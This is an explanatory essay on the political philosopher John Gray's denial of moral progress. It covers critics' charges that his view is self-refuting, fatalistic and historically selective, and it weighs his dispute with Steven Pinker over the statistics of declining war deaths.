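# Criticisms of John Gray's pessimism and his replies

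## What does Gray claim about progress and humanism?

John Gray (born 1948) is an English political philosopher who argues that moral and political progress is a myth. He accepts that science and technology advance, but says that people do not become better or wiser as their knowledge grows. He argues that modern societies inherited their belief in human improvement from Christianity. He made this case most famously in *Straw Dogs* (2002), a book of short linked essays, and has restated it for more than twenty years. His critics raise four main objections: that his argument is self-refuting, that it gives nobody a reason to act, that he selects historical evidence to suit his conclusion, and that he caricatures humanism and science.

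Gray grew up in a working-class family in South Shields, in the north-east of England, and studied at Oxford, where he later became professor of politics. He then moved to the London School of Economics as professor of European thought. He left academic life around the end of 2007, partly to reach readers outside universities, as he told the economist Tyler Cowen in *John Gray on Pessimism, Liberalism, and Theism* (2023), an episode of the podcast *Conversations with Tyler*. He voted Labour into the mid-1970s, then backed the New Right, the free-market movement of Margaret Thatcher and the economist Friedrich Hayek. By the 1990s he had decided that unrestrained markets destroy the settled ways of life they depend on, and he called the project "a Maoism of the Right". He tried conservatism but gave it up because he thought markets had left too little to conserve. In *False Dawn* (1998) he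 attacked global free markets, and a few years later he attacked humanism as a whole. The political theorist Bacon (2010), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, finds that Gray was consistently hostile to utopian projects, meaning attempts to use politics to achieve a single human good. On that reading, Gray found the same fault in successive creeds, including some he had held himself.

Gray develops his later argument in five books. *Straw Dogs* takes its title from a line of Lao Tzu, in which heaven and earth treat all creatures as straw dogs. In *Black Mass* (2007) Gray traces communism, Nazism and the neoconservatism of George W. Bush's government back to Christian sects that expected the end of the world. In *The Silence of Animals* (2013) he returns to progress as a myth. *The Soul of the Marionette* (2015) starts from an essay on puppets by the Romantic writer Heinrich von Kleist and turns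 to human freedom; the reviewer for the magazine Standpoint read it as fatalism. In *The New Leviathans* (2023), which the New Statesman's author's note to *The biggest threat to freedom in the West is liberalism itself* names as his latest book, Gray reads present-day politics through Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher of the strong state. *John Gray's challenge to liberals* (d'Ancona, 2023) reports that Gray regards Hobbes as a liberal, and perhaps the only one "still worth reading". Gray also wrote a short book on cats, *Feline Philosophy*, which he described in *John Gray on Cats and the Meaning of Life*, in Oxford's alumni magazine QUAD, as "a summation" of some twenty years of his thinking.

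### The argument in steps

Gray defined progress for Cowen as people largely keeping what they have gained while they go on to gain more, so a temporary improvement doesn't count. Humanism usually means a secular ethics centred on human welfare, but in *Straw Dogs* Gray writes that "it means belief in progress". In the passage quoted in Whereof One Can Speak's *Straw Dogs*, a believer in progress thinks that humans can use growing scientific knowledge to escape the limits on other animals' lives. So a humanist in Gray's sense holds that humans differ in kind from other animals and can together direct their own future. He contrasts this with naturalism, the view that humans are wholly part of nature and subject to its laws. Many secular humanists would call themselves naturalists, but Gray thinks that nobody can consistently be both.

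Gray's essay *An illusion with a future*, from the early 2000s, is the fullest short statement of his argument. The summary below adds some points from the books and the interview.

1. Scientific knowledge accumulates. Each generation starts from what earlier ones found out. Gray has no patience with people who doubt this, and he points to the growth of human power as proof: there are more humans than ever, and they are changing the climate and driving other species to extinction. He has since become a little more guarded. In the 2023 interview he noted that over the last 3,000 years people have often lost technologies and skills, and could do so again. The critic Richard King, in *Prophet of gloom*, thinks that Gray's line between scientific and human progress had already begun to blur in *The Silence of Animals*.

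2. Ethics and politics do not accumulate. Gray regards them as practical skills for coping with conflict, closer to the arts than to physics. A textbook can carry a scientific result to people who had no part in finding it. Restraint and toleration do not travel so easily, and each generation has to learn them again.

3. People can therefore lose the moral and political gains they make. One of Gray's examples is torture, which the United States used on terrorist suspects after a long period in which liberals had treated the question as closed. More knowledge is no protection, because people can put it to any use. Science has raised living standards, and it has also spread weapons of mass destruction.

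4. Human nature and conflicts of value explain why. Knowledge changes but human needs stay much the same, and they pull against each other. Justice clashes with mercy, and personal autonomy with social cohesion. Some goods even rest on evils, as when peace follows from conquest. These are conflicts between things that really are good, so learning more facts will not dissolve them. Nor does Gray expect people to become more reasonable. Humans, he writes in a line that The National Interest's *The Fallacy of Human Freedom* quotes, are "only ever partly and intermittently rational".

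5. Belief in progress is Christian salvation in secular form. Aristotle saw no more meaning in history than in the growth and decay of plants, and Hindus and Buddhists looked for liberation from time. Christians made history into a moral drama that begins with a rebellion against God and ends with the Last Judgment. In early nineteenth-century France, Henri de Saint-Simon and Auguste Comte, the founders of positivism, kept the hope of salvation and looked to science to deliver it. They even devised a Religion of Humanity, with priests and a costume that buttoned up the back, so that believers had to help one another dress. Gray finds the same hope of remaking humanity in Marxism, Nazism, neoliberalism and radical Islam.

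6. Humanity is not a collective agent, that is, a group able to form a purpose and act on it as one. "'Humanity' does not exist," Gray writes in *Straw Dogs*, as a study of his idea of progress in E-International Relations records. He told Cowen that the human species is no more an agent than any other species, and that people who talk about what humanity is doing make "a category error". In the interview he still speaks of groups and traditions, each with its own purposes. A passage that Studio Tendra's *Posted without comment* reproduces is starker: it leaves "only ephemeral struggling animals".

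Gray uses the contrast between science and ethics, and his account of human nature, to argue that progress does not happen. He uses the story about Christianity to explain why people believe in progress anyway. That story cannot show by itself that the belief is false, since a true belief may have a religious origin. Gray partly concedes this point. He borrows Freud's notion of an illusion, a belief that people hold because they need it, and allows that illusions "may contain grains of truth". His denial of collective agency concerns the separate question of who could steer humanity towards a better future if one were possible.

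### Two claims about lost gains

Gray makes a weak claim and a strong claim about progress and humanism, and he moves between them without warning.

The weak claim is that moral and political gains are always reversible. In a passage reprinted on the website Farnam Street, Gray writes that "what is gained in one generation may be lost in the next". In the 2023 interview he said that progress, even in science and technology, "can always be reversed", and that ethical and political progress is even more fragile, "but it does occur".

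The strong claim is that people soon lose these gains, or that losses cancel them out. In *An illusion with a future* Gray attributes this view to Hume, Hobbes and other earlier thinkers, and then endorses it as the lesson of any view of human prospects free of groundless hope. He writes that they believed "what was gained in one generation would surely be lost in another". The weaker passage has almost the same sentence, with "may" in place of "would surely". He adds that in ethics and politics there is "only recurring gain and loss". *Straw Dogs* has the bluntest version: "Outside of science, progress is simply a myth." In *Heresies* (2004) he grants that human life can improve, but says the error lies in "imagining that improvement can ever be cumulative". Bacon summarises the position as the view that people are likely to lose an improvement after "a generation or two".

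Gray makes both the strong claim and the weak one in the 2023 interview, so they can't be divided into an earlier and a later view. He also says there that history will go on, ethically and politically, "pretty much exactly as before". When Cowen brought up Japan since 1950 and South Korea since 1960, Gray replied that the past is full of fifty-year stretches of improvement that a war or a pestilence then undid. He complained that economists and social theorists base nearly everything on the last 300 years. His definition of progress causes trouble here too. If progress means gains that people largely keep, then saying that ethical progress occurs implies that some moral gains last. He was probably using the word loosely to mean improvement, which he has never denied.

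The gap between the claims is wide, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose each generation runs a fixed risk of losing some gain, say the abolition of slavery. If the risk is one in a hundred, the gain has an even chance of lasting about 69 generations, or roughly 1,700 years. If the risk is one in two, it has an even chance of surviving the next generation. The weak claim is true in both cases, because the risk is never zero, but only the second case looks like the strong claim. We can't tell from the six steps which case we are in. Each generation must relearn ethics and politics, which is a reason to think the risk is real, but Gray needs evidence from history to show that it is high.

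Gray also needs the strong claim, or something close to it, to disagree with many people. He himself writes that "No one imagines progress to be inevitable", and someone who thinks progress is possible but not guaranteed can accept the weak claim without changing their mind.

Gray does not think any of this is especially gloomy. He told Cowen about some Californians he met in the 1980s who planned to have their bodies or brains frozen, hoping later technology would revive them. He asked why they assumed that American capitalism, the law of contract and the firm storing their brains would all still exist in 2085. They were aghast and called this apocalyptic pessimism. Gray thought he was merely expecting history to carry on as normal. His question is a strong objection only if institutions fail fairly often over a century, because the mere possibility that progress could be reversed would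 have given the Californians little reason to cancel their plans.

### What he recommends instead

In politics Gray recommends modus vivendi, the peaceful coexistence of ways of life with different values. He bases this on value pluralism, the view that some genuine goods conflict and no common standard ranks them. He developed his pluralism from the work of the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Bacon describes three levels of conflict. Two values can conflict, as liberty and equality do. A single value can have rival interpretations, and Berlin thought that liberty had at least two. Whole ways of life can also honour different virtues. For example, Homer's heroes and the Sermon on the Mount offer incompatible pictures of a good person, and Gray sees no neutral standpoint from which to judge between them.

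Berlin concluded that people need a protected area of personal freedom in which to choose among such goods. Gray thinks this does not follow. If no value outranks all the others, neither does freedom, and a liberal state is one acceptable arrangement among several. He therefore wants liberals to "step back from Kant to Hobbes". By this he means that they should stop looking for the one regime that reason would approve everywhere and settle for peace between people who will go on disagreeing.

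Gray still holds that some ways of life "are bad for everyone". The study in E-International Relations lists evils that he thinks no society can pass off as its own idea of the good, including enduring poverty, preventable disease, persecution, torture and genocide. Gray needs universal standards of this kind because, as he points out, without them it would make no sense to talk of either progress or decline. Bacon suspects that this universal minimum brings back some of the Enlightenment liberalism that Gray says he has left behind. In Gray's view, governments can hold these evils off for a time but should not expect to abolish them.

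Gray recommends a life of contemplation. *Straw Dogs* ends with the question of whether the aim of life could be "simply to see", and elsewhere in the book he prefers seeing the world rightly to changing it. Some readers take this as nihilism, the view that nothing has value or is worth doing. But Gray does not favour withdrawal. In Conversations with Tyler he criticised the Epicureans, ancient philosophers who sought calm by asking little of life, and said that avoiding love affairs to avoid disappointment was a "rather miserable" way to live. The pessimist he praised was Joseph Conrad, who ran guns, survived shipwrecks and then wrote his novels in his third language.

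Gray does not expect modern societies to give up their faith in progress. He grants that the illusion has sometimes been benign, and himself asks whether anyone would have abolished slavery without hope of a better future. He had sketched a more modest idea of progress that respected the Earth's limits, but he came to doubt that any such theory could prevail once people felt that vital necessities were under threat. He also does not think argument will do much to dislodge the belief, which he writes is too deep in modern life and "cannot be given up by an act of will".

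## Does his argument undermine itself or leave no reason to act?

Gray doubts that argument will do much to shift the belief in progress, and in *Straw Dogs* he also doubts that human minds are very good at finding the truth. Some critics say this position undermines itself, because if it were true, nobody would have a good reason to believe it. Others worry that readers who do believe it may become nihilists, or fatalists who think that nothing they try will change what happens.

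### Why trust an evolved mind?

The trouble comes from the first chapter of *Straw Dogs*, where Gray writes: "The human mind serves evolutionary success, not truth." Anyone who thinks otherwise, he adds, has gone back to believing that humans are different from all other animals. The charge against him takes four steps:

1. Natural selection shaped human minds for survival and reproduction, and not for finding the truth.
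2. So the fact that a human mind arrived at a belief is no reason to think the belief true.
3. A human mind arrived at the claims in *Straw Dogs*, and another arrived at Darwin's theory, on which Gray rests the first step.
4. So readers have no reason to believe *Straw Dogs*, including what it says about minds.

Gray's evidence for the first step is mostly about deception. Ravens pretend to hide food in one place and put it somewhere else. The biologist Robert Trivers argued that selection favours a degree of self-deception, because people who believe their own lies tell them better. A lover who promises to be faithful for ever is more convincing if he means it, though no more likely to keep the promise. Gray concludes that truth "has no systematic evolutionary advantage over error".

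This evidence does not support the second step. A raven that fakes a hiding place has to know where the real one is. Self-deception can help when a false belief makes someone more persuasive or attractive, but nobody gains by deceiving himself about where a cliff edge is. The examples support the weaker claim that people's judgment is unreliable on subjects where a mistake flatters them or helps them win others over. Gray could use this weaker premise without refuting himself, since belief in progress is flattering. But pessimism has its rewards too. The philosopher Simon Critchley, reviewing *The Silence of Animals* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, writes that few intellectual pleasures are more refined than sitting in "an impregnably defended conceptual cul-de-sac". Gray told Cowen in Conversations with Tyler that his low expectations bring him pleasant surprises.

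One reply on Gray's behalf is that science is a partial exception. Gray grudgingly says so himself: "now and then, perhaps", science can be free of practical needs and serve the pursuit of truth. This exception would allow readers to believe Darwin. But Gray also holds that scientific knowledge steadily accumulates, so the exception would have to be far larger than "now and then". In that case, people have found ways to correct for the biases of their own minds, as no other animal has, which is close to what his humanist opponents think. The exception also does not cover most of *Straw Dogs*, which is history of ideas, not science. Gray's own ideas belong to the history of ideas, which he called "absolutely replete with absurdities" in a 2018 interview with the Church Times.

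Another reply is that a sceptic may use an argument and then discard it. Ancient sceptics compared their arguments to a purgative drug, which leaves the body along with whatever it clears out. On this reading, Gray uses Darwin's theory because his humanist opponents accept it. He argues that the theory has no place for their hopes, so they must give up one or the other. He can make this argument without believing the theory himself. He comes close to saying so in his foreword to the 2003 paperback, where he denies that neo-Darwinism is the final account of human beings and says that he "deployed" it "strategically" to break up the humanist worldview.

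But Gray never discards his arguments. Later in the same chapter he writes that Darwin's theory "shows the truth of naturalism". *Reply to Critics* (Gray 2006), his answer to a journal issue about his work, says in its abstract that the job of political theory is to frame "a true view of humans and their circumstances". He told Cowen that he was just trying to "tell things the way they are". Someone with those aims needs his arguments to remain sound after he has used them. So Gray gives the first reply in one hedged sentence and gives only about half of the second reply, and neither rescues the sweeping claim about human minds.

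He may well know this. The quotation site Quotewise attributes to him a passage that calls scientific naturalism "self-defeating" because, if beliefs survive for reasons unconnected with truth, nobody can know that scientific theories are true. The site gives no context for the passage, so Gray could be describing somebody else's argument.

The charge probably does little damage to Gray's argument. Just before the sentence about evolution, he makes a more modest claim, that knowledge and well-being are different things and that learning the truth does not make people free. He says there that "we need not doubt the reality of truth" to accept this. He needs only this claim to argue against progress, and his case that people lose their moral gains rests on history. A reader who rejects the sentence about evolution would still have to answer that historical case.

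The Dish's *Giving Gray Some Shade* (2014) quotes a shorter version of the charge from Anthony McCarthy's review of *The Silence of Animals*. Gray writes in the book, "When truth is at odds with meaning, it is meaning that wins", and McCarthy asks whether that is true. It can be, if Gray is describing what people usually do. The objection works only if he means that meaning always wins, for everyone including himself.

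### What Gray keeps from his opponents

Bacon argues that Gray is inconsistent in a different way, because he shares two ambitions that he condemns in Enlightenment liberalism: changing people's beliefs by reasoning with them and setting standards for every society.

Gray thinks the belief that one way of life is right for everybody is an illusion. If a culture fully accepted value pluralism, he writes, its rivalries with other cultures would dissolve. The political theorist John Horton objected that followers of a universal religion would then find their way of life worth less than they had supposed. Gray answered that many worthwhile lives have rested on illusions. Bacon accepts this but points out that people don't draw value from an illusion when they know it is one. He also notes that Gray says modus vivendi does not "aim to convert the world to value pluralism", but elsewhere says the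 two "cannot be decoupled".

Gray has a way out here, which Bacon himself suggests. Hobbes did not ask the warring parties to agree about why peace was good. They could stop fighting because they were tired or afraid, and Gray could settle for that. He would have to stop treating pluralism as the cure for religious conflict, but he has moved that way in any case. He told Cowen that he was not trying to convert anyone, and that he didn't mind if readers threw his book against the wall. (One reviewer had already done something like it. In her review of Bari (2013), in *The Silence of Animals*, Shahidha Bari recalls hurling *Straw Dogs* across a room and chipping a china swan.)

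Bacon also challenges Gray's claim that some evils are bad for everyone. If a value such as liberty has rival interpretations, he argues, then so do evils. Singapore allows religious practice but forbids people to seek converts, and Gray accepts this as a legitimate way to keep the peace. A believer whose faith commands preaching might call it persecution, which Gray himself lists as a universal evil. Drawing on the literary theorist Stanley Fish, Bacon argues that a rule like "don't be cruel" is either too general to settle any dispute or specific enough for people to dispute it. In *Gray's Anatomy by John Gray*, the philosopher Floris van den Berg reaches a similar verdict on Gray's collected essays, calling Gray an unwilling secular humanist.

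Gray replies that these standards rest on experience rather than agreement, since torture does much the same thing to people whatever their creed. That seems right for the clear cases, and a doubtful case in Singapore doesn't make the judgement about torture doubtful. But the appeal to experience doesn't settle what else belongs on the list of things that are bad for everyone. If Bacon is right, Gray is more of a liberal than he admits, though he could still be right about progress. The list also helps him answer the charge of nihilism, because if some things are bad for everyone, everyone has a reason to prevent them.

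David Bromwich, in The New York Review of Books, finds that Gray keeps another idea he has rejected, free will. In *The Soul of the Marionette*, Gray takes up Kleist's idea that puppets dance more gracefully than people because they have no self-consciousness, and he uses it against modern ideas of freedom. But on the last page he wants his readers to shoulder "the burden of choice". Bromwich also points out a smaller inconsistency. Gray states as fact that we have no clear insight into what moves us, then says that a split in the self is what makes us human. Bromwich replies that knowing we are split is itself an insight.

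Bromwich also grants that Gray settles on a moderate view, that humans are not exceptions to the laws of nature. That view leaves room for choice. Suppose a woman weighs up two jobs and takes one. Earlier causes may have produced her deliberation, but it is still one of the causes of her choice. A fatalist has to say that she would have ended up in the same job whatever she thought, and nothing in the laws of nature implies that. In *Straw Dogs* Gray writes that we "control very little of what we most care about", which still leaves us some control.

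### Passivity and meaning

In *Gray's Anatomy* (The Nation, 2003), Danny Postel reviewed *Straw Dogs* together with its sequel, *Al Qaeda and What It Means to Be Modern*. He called the first book "a program for complete political passivity". Gray had blamed the destruction of nature on the evolutionary success of "an exceptionally rapacious primate", not on capitalism or human institutions. Postel asked why, in that case, anyone should bother with the Kyoto Protocol or alternative energy. He found the same tone in the second book, in sentences such as "geopolitical upheaval is unavoidable". Yet Gray closes that book by calling for fresh thinking about how different regimes and ways of life can coexist in peace. Postel couldn't see why anyone should consider Gray's proposals after reading in *Straw Dogs* that lovers of the Earth dream of a time "when humans have ceased to matter".

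The charge of fatalism is partly fair. Gray writes that humankind "seems fated" to wreck the balance of life on Earth. He says that people whose hopes are not centred on their own species know the outcome "is not in human hands", and that they act from "an ancient instinct" without expecting to succeed. But in the paperback foreword he also describes political programmes as "modest devices for coping with recurring evils", and a fatalist would see no point in such devices. Newey (2006) describes the tension well in *Gray's Blues*, where he says that Gray's pessimism keeps pushing him away from politics but that he has found it impossible to give politics up.

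Gray's answers to practical questions are not fatalistic either. When Cowen asked how he would direct a billion dollars, Gray chose the conservation of animals and their environments. He would probably favour gorillas and tigers over ants, judging that money would make more difference to them because most kinds of ants will survive whatever happens.

Critchley objects to the withdrawal in Gray's outlook, which he calls "passive nihilism". The passive nihilist finds the world meaningless, decides that acting is pointless, and retires to a safe distance to enjoy poetry or botany. One of the heroes of Gray's *The Silence of Animals* is J. A. Baker, who spent ten years watching peregrine falcons in a narrow stretch of Essex and tried to see the land as they did. Critchley feels the attraction of such a life but thinks people should resist it, partly because it contains so little love between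 people. He also credits Gray with "a politics of the least worst", in which civilised constraints keep the very worst from happening.

These two pictures of Gray are hard to fit together, because the people who maintain the constraints can't spend ten years watching falcons. Davis argues in *John Gray's Political Philosophy* that a few people can leave politics without much effect, but that if millions left, it is hard to believe politics would go as well as it does now. So contemplation works as advice for some readers but not for all of them. As for love, when Cowen asked Gray what he would sacrifice his life for, he said, "Not for humanity, that's for sure," but that he would do it for someone or something he loved.

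*Is John Gray a Nihilist?* (Kateb, 2006) answers no, defining a nihilist as someone who wants nothingness in place of what exists. Kateb does find that Gray contemplates the end of the human race "with calm and even some pleasure", but attributes this to Gray's horror at human destruction of nature, which implies that he values nature. Gray is therefore not a nihilist in the more usual sense either, of believing that nothing has value. Kateb even thinks that *Straw Dogs* may lead some readers to "a chastened humanism". *The valley of the shadow*, a review in The Economist, agrees that Gray never proposes nihilism, but complains that his demolitions lead to a void.

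In a passage of *Reply to Critics* that Bacon quotes, Gray answers that the lack of meaning in history frightens only people who have taken over from Christianity a need to find some there. He had written in *Straw Dogs* that most humans who ever lived did not think they could remake the world, and that a great many of them were happy. This is a reasonable partial answer, because people can act without a theory of history, as a nurse does when looking after a sick child. But by Gray's account, most of his readers have inherited the need to find meaning in history, and he allows in *Straw Dogs* that for people today "an irrational faith in progress may be the only antidote to nihilism". He is less gentle in a radio discussion quoted on the quotation page *John Gray (philosopher)*. People had often told him that they wouldn't get up in the morning if they agreed with him, and he advised them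 to stay in bed a bit longer, in case they found a better reason for getting up.

Whether action can change anything is a separate question from whether it is worthwhile, and Gray answers it best in an interview with Matthew Reisz (2009), *'History goes on; human beings don't change very much'*. He said that accepting our flaws "need not be paralysing" and could make us "more flexible and resourceful". He thought belief in progress was more dangerous, "a sort of narcotic" that stops people from taking precautions against an economic collapse or the rise of the far Right. His example was the end of the Soviet Union, which he had welcomed as "a great advance" while immediately worrying about what came next. Foundations, meanwhile, stopped paying for foreign-policy programmes because they expected a world without conflict. Precautions make sense only if people can prevent or soften some disasters,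 so this answer is incompatible with fatalism. Gray also said he sometimes thought of writing a book called "In Defence of Shabbiness", about the deals and compromises on which politics mostly depends.

Gray was less convincing on motivation. Cowen suggested it was a good thing that the Japanese of 1950 and the South Koreans of 1960 never had Gray's books, since they believed in progress and made it happen. Gray replied that they didn't need his works, then argued about the history. He had already conceded that his outlook "could have an effect on people's motivation", adding that he was neither an evangelist nor a therapist. Later he argued that pessimists are more likely to live adventurously because they care less than optimists about whether they win or lose. That may be true of someone setting off into the Amazon, but it is not much help to someone running a vaccination campaign, who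 ought to care very much about succeeding.

### Giving up on progress without giving up on reform

Raymond Tallis, a long-standing critic of anti-humanism, objects to its denial that people are capable of true agency and to its disbelief in progress through well-intentioned rational action. He raises both objections against Gray in *Fifty Shades of Black*, but the two views are separate, because people can act and change things even if none of the changes last.

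Gray's strong claim, that people soon lose their moral and political gains, reduces the value of reforms but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the generation that wins a reform keeps it, and each later generation has an even chance of losing it if it has survived until then. The reform then benefits two generations on average (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). If the risk is one in a hundred, it benefits a hundred generations on average. The higher risk therefore divides the average benefit by fifty, which is a big loss. But if the reform is the abolition of slavery, two generations means about fifty years without slavery, and few people would call that pointless.

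Gray's own favourite example of improvement, the treatment of toothache, supports the same point. He reminded Cowen of the essayist Thomas De Quincey's estimate that toothache made up a quarter or a third of all human suffering. Stopping that pain is worthwhile even though it doesn't make humanity better and the patient will still die eventually.

O'Donnell (2022), in *Pessimism, Political Critique, and the Contingently Bad Life*, suggests that many people assume a pessimist must be a fatalist because pessimists often describe permanent limits on human life and present them as beyond the reach of politics. Gray does this when he calls the frailty of human nature an insoluble problem. But politics can reduce the harm that frail people do to each other without curing their frailty, and this is more or less what Gray wants from a modus vivendi.

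People who stop believing in progress should choose different reforms. If gains are short-lived, it is harder to justify imposing great suffering now for a better society later, which is Gray's complaint against the Soviet Union. Reforms that bring quick benefits look better by comparison, and so does spending on maintaining what people already have. Gray's preferences mostly fit this pattern. He told Reisz that high-tech fixes were "not just useful but essential", because the world could not support its present population with traditional farming and almost no fossil fuels or nuclear power.

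The charge of fatalism does hold where Gray says that people cannot do some particular thing, such as save the environment or control technology. These conclusions don't follow from the claim that gains don't last, because people have to make a gain before they can lose it. They don't follow from the claim that humanity is not an agent either, since governments and companies are agents and can sometimes do these things. Each conclusion needs its own evidence about who could act and what obstacles they face.

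## Is he fair to history, humanism and science?

Gray's strong claim, that people soon lose their moral and political gains, needs historical evidence, and his critics say he picks the evidence to suit it. His main dispute is with Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who argues that violence has declined over human history.

### The dispute with Steven Pinker

Pinker made his case in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), using many graphs. Part of the book concerns what he calls the Long Peace, the period since 1945 in which great powers and developed states have stopped fighting each other. He doesn't think this peace is certain to last, but he thinks something fundamental has changed, and he gives most of the credit to a set of ideas he calls Enlightenment humanism.

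In his Prospect magazine review, *Delusions of peace*, Gray (2011) answered that rich countries had "exported their conflicts". He listed Korea, Malaya, Kenya, Angola, Afghanistan and other places where the great powers pursued their rivalries without fighting each other directly. He also thought the causes Pinker gave for the peace were "contingent and reversible". Growth may falter, and building democratic nation-states had itself involved ethnic cleansing. Pinker had partly credited the fall in American crime to the jailing of more than two million people, and Gray doubted that a prison system of that size was an advance in civilisation.

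Yet Gray also wrote, "No doubt we have become less violent in some ways." A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, a centre for practical ethics, complained that he had given reasons to doubt Pinker's explanation of the decline but none to doubt the decline itself. The complaint is mostly fair. A list of proxy wars shows that the Cold War was bloody, but not that it was as bloody as what came before. The point about exported wars is better, because a count of deaths in Europe alone would miss those wars. But it can't explain away the worldwide fall in deaths that Pinker's figures show for the decades after 1945.

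Gray criticized the figures themselves in a March 2015 Guardian essay, which the science journalist John Horgan quotes in Scientific American's *Steven Pinker, John Gray and the End of War*. Gray called the statistics "murky", said they left out a vast range of casualties, and compared them to the obsidian mirrors in which Aztec soothsayers looked for signs of the future. He also restated the strong claim, writing that "peace and freedom alternate with war and tyranny".

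Pinker replied that Gray was "howlingly, flat-earth, couldn't-be-more-wrong wrong". By the time of the Korean War, he said, the rate of death in war was less than a tenth of its 1940s peak, and by the mid-2000s it had dropped another hundredfold. Declines that steep would remain even if the counts were badly off. Gray's long list of recent violence, he argued, showed only that violence had not fallen to zero. Pinker also accused him of the gambler's fallacy for assuming that major wars come in cycles and that one is now due. To show why numbers matter, he compared the 8.5 million battle deaths of the First World War with the 5,000 deaths in eastern Ukraine.

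The logic of this reply is sound, but almost any later year looks peaceful when the comparison starts at the peak of the worst war on record. The Ukrainian example has also become less convincing. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program's latest release, *UCDP* (2026), records at least 94,700 deaths in the war between Russia and Ukraine in 2025 alone. Gray had named Ukraine among the horrors he thought Pinker discounted.

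Horgan sided with Pinker on the decline in violence and called Gray's denial of human progress "absurd". But he agreed with Gray that a single nuclear explosion could shatter the Long Peace, and that Pinker plays down the violence of Western powers. He found both men too deterministic, which is a little unfair to Pinker, who had allowed that major wars could return. Horgan also noted that Gray accepts Pinker's claim that prehistoric people killed each other at very high rates, which Horgan thinks archaeology contradicts. If he is right, Gray missed one of his better arguments, because a less violent prehistory would make the long-run decline smaller.

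### Counting rare, enormous wars

Part of the quarrel is about whether to count deaths or death rates. Rates make the distant past look much worse than totals do. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each caused more than 3,000 casualties. By their middle estimates, the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed 13 million people and the Second World War killed 73 million. But only about 240 million people were alive at the time of the rebellion, so it killed 5.4% of humanity, against 3.2% for the Second World War.

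Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, objects that dividing war deaths by world population makes odd assumptions, for instance that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. This is a good reason not to use rates to measure how warlike people are, but it doesn't apply when the question is how likely a person is to die in a war, which is a large part of what Pinker cares about.

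The death tolls for older wars are also unreliable. The toll for the An Lushan rebellion rests on a drop in the Chinese tax census, and some of that drop may reflect a shortage of tax collectors afterward. Cirillo and Taleb think the true figure could be a tenth as large. Historians also group decades of separate fighting under one name, such as the Mongol invasions, which makes early wars look bigger. Some counts include deaths from famine, while others include only soldiers. These problems weaken comparisons with the distant past more than they weaken Pinker's figures for the years since 1945.

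The harder problem for Pinker is that a few gigantic wars account for a large share of all war deaths. Clauset illustrates this by imagining that Americans' heights varied in the same general way as the sizes of wars, with the average still at 1.7 metres. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past them in a line would see one tiny person after another and might conclude that giants had died out.

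Suppose that great wars arrive at random, once a century on average, and that the odds never change. The chance of a gap of at least *t* years is then e^(−*t*/100). For the 70 years between the end of the Second World War and the exchange in the Guardian, this is e^(−0.7), or about 50%. So a peace that long is not surprising even if the world has not become safer. The gap would have to reach 300 years before its chance fell to 5%.

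A long peace is still some evidence for Pinker. If the true rate had dropped to one great war every 500 years, the chance of a 70-year gap would be about 87%. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely should then put about 64% on the lower one. That modest shift supports much less confidence than either man's tone suggests.

Cirillo and Taleb reach a similar result with real data. Conflicts with at least 5 million casualties were about 93 years apart on average, so sixty years without one show very little. When they scaled casualties in past wars to today's population, the average gap fell to about 35 years. On the same assumption that wars occur at random, sixty years without one would have about an 18% chance, which is more awkward for Gray but still not rare.

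Clauset used 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 to test whether the relative peace since 1940 could be due to chance. He counted a war as large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, as the deadliest quarter did. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, about one every six years, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, about one every thirteen. He then simulated many alternative histories, keeping the starting dates of all 95 wars but drawing each war's size at random from the historical list. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940, although the simulation included no trend toward less deadly wars. He estimates that the present pattern would have to last about another hundred years before chance became an implausible explanation.

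This test would miss a moderate improvement because there are so few large wars, and Clauset says he can rule out only a dramatic change. The test also favours chance as an explanation, because it counts a quiet stretch anywhere in the 180 years, whereas people had particular reasons, such as nuclear weapons, to expect a change after 1945. In Gray's favour, Clauset suggests that wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia may have offset the peace in Europe, and may even be causally connected with it, which is close to what Gray meant by exported conflicts.

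Other statisticians do find a change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled battle deaths in wars of all sizes and found that 1950 was the most likely date for an improvement. *Pi-Change* (2026), which looks for breaks in a series, also supports the long peace. Its result is less independent than it sounds, because the researchers specified in advance that 1914 and 1939 were plausible dates for a break.

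A survey of forecasting research, *Forecasting* (2020), overstates the support for Gray when it concludes that recent analyses "confirm" his view. Cirillo and Taleb themselves write that present data are "not in favor (nor against)" a structural change. Gray had called the Long Peace a delusion, "just as ephemeral" as the economic boom that ended in the financial crisis. The statistics don't let Pinker rule out luck, but they also don't show that the peace will fail, and Gray needs positive evidence for that.

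In 2025 Uppsala University recorded 65 conflicts involving states, eight of them between states. Both numbers are the highest since its records begin in 1946. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people that year. Some 76,500 of them were victims of what Uppsala calls one-sided violence, largely because of massacres of civilians in Sudan. A count of battle deaths alone would leave these people out, so Gray was right to ask who goes uncounted. Even so, the total comes to about 3 deaths per 100,000 people, whereas the Second World War killed more than 500 per 100,000 each year by Cirillo and Taleb's middle estimate. The last few years are good evidence that peace is reversible, but death rates remain far below those of the 1940s.

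### Slavery and torture

Laws are easier to date than trends in violence, so they make a cleaner test of Gray's two claims. Pinker names the abolition of slavery as an obvious case of progress. Its history includes reversals. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and France abolished it again only in 1848. In the twentieth century, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union subjected millions of people to forced labour. These reversals fit the weak claim, that people can always lose what they have gained.

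The strong claim fits the history of abolition less well. Brazil was the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery, in 1888, and no country there has made it legal again. If each generation had an even chance of losing the reform, it would have had about a 3% chance of lasting five generations, and it has lasted longer than that. Gray could correctly answer that forced labour continues under other names, but a person held illegally can at least appeal to the law, and the captor has to hide.

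Abolition shows that some very large gains can last much longer than a generation or two. But it would be a mistake to rest too much on this one reform. Anyone who picks it because it lasted is being selective, as Gray's critics say he is when he picks collapses.

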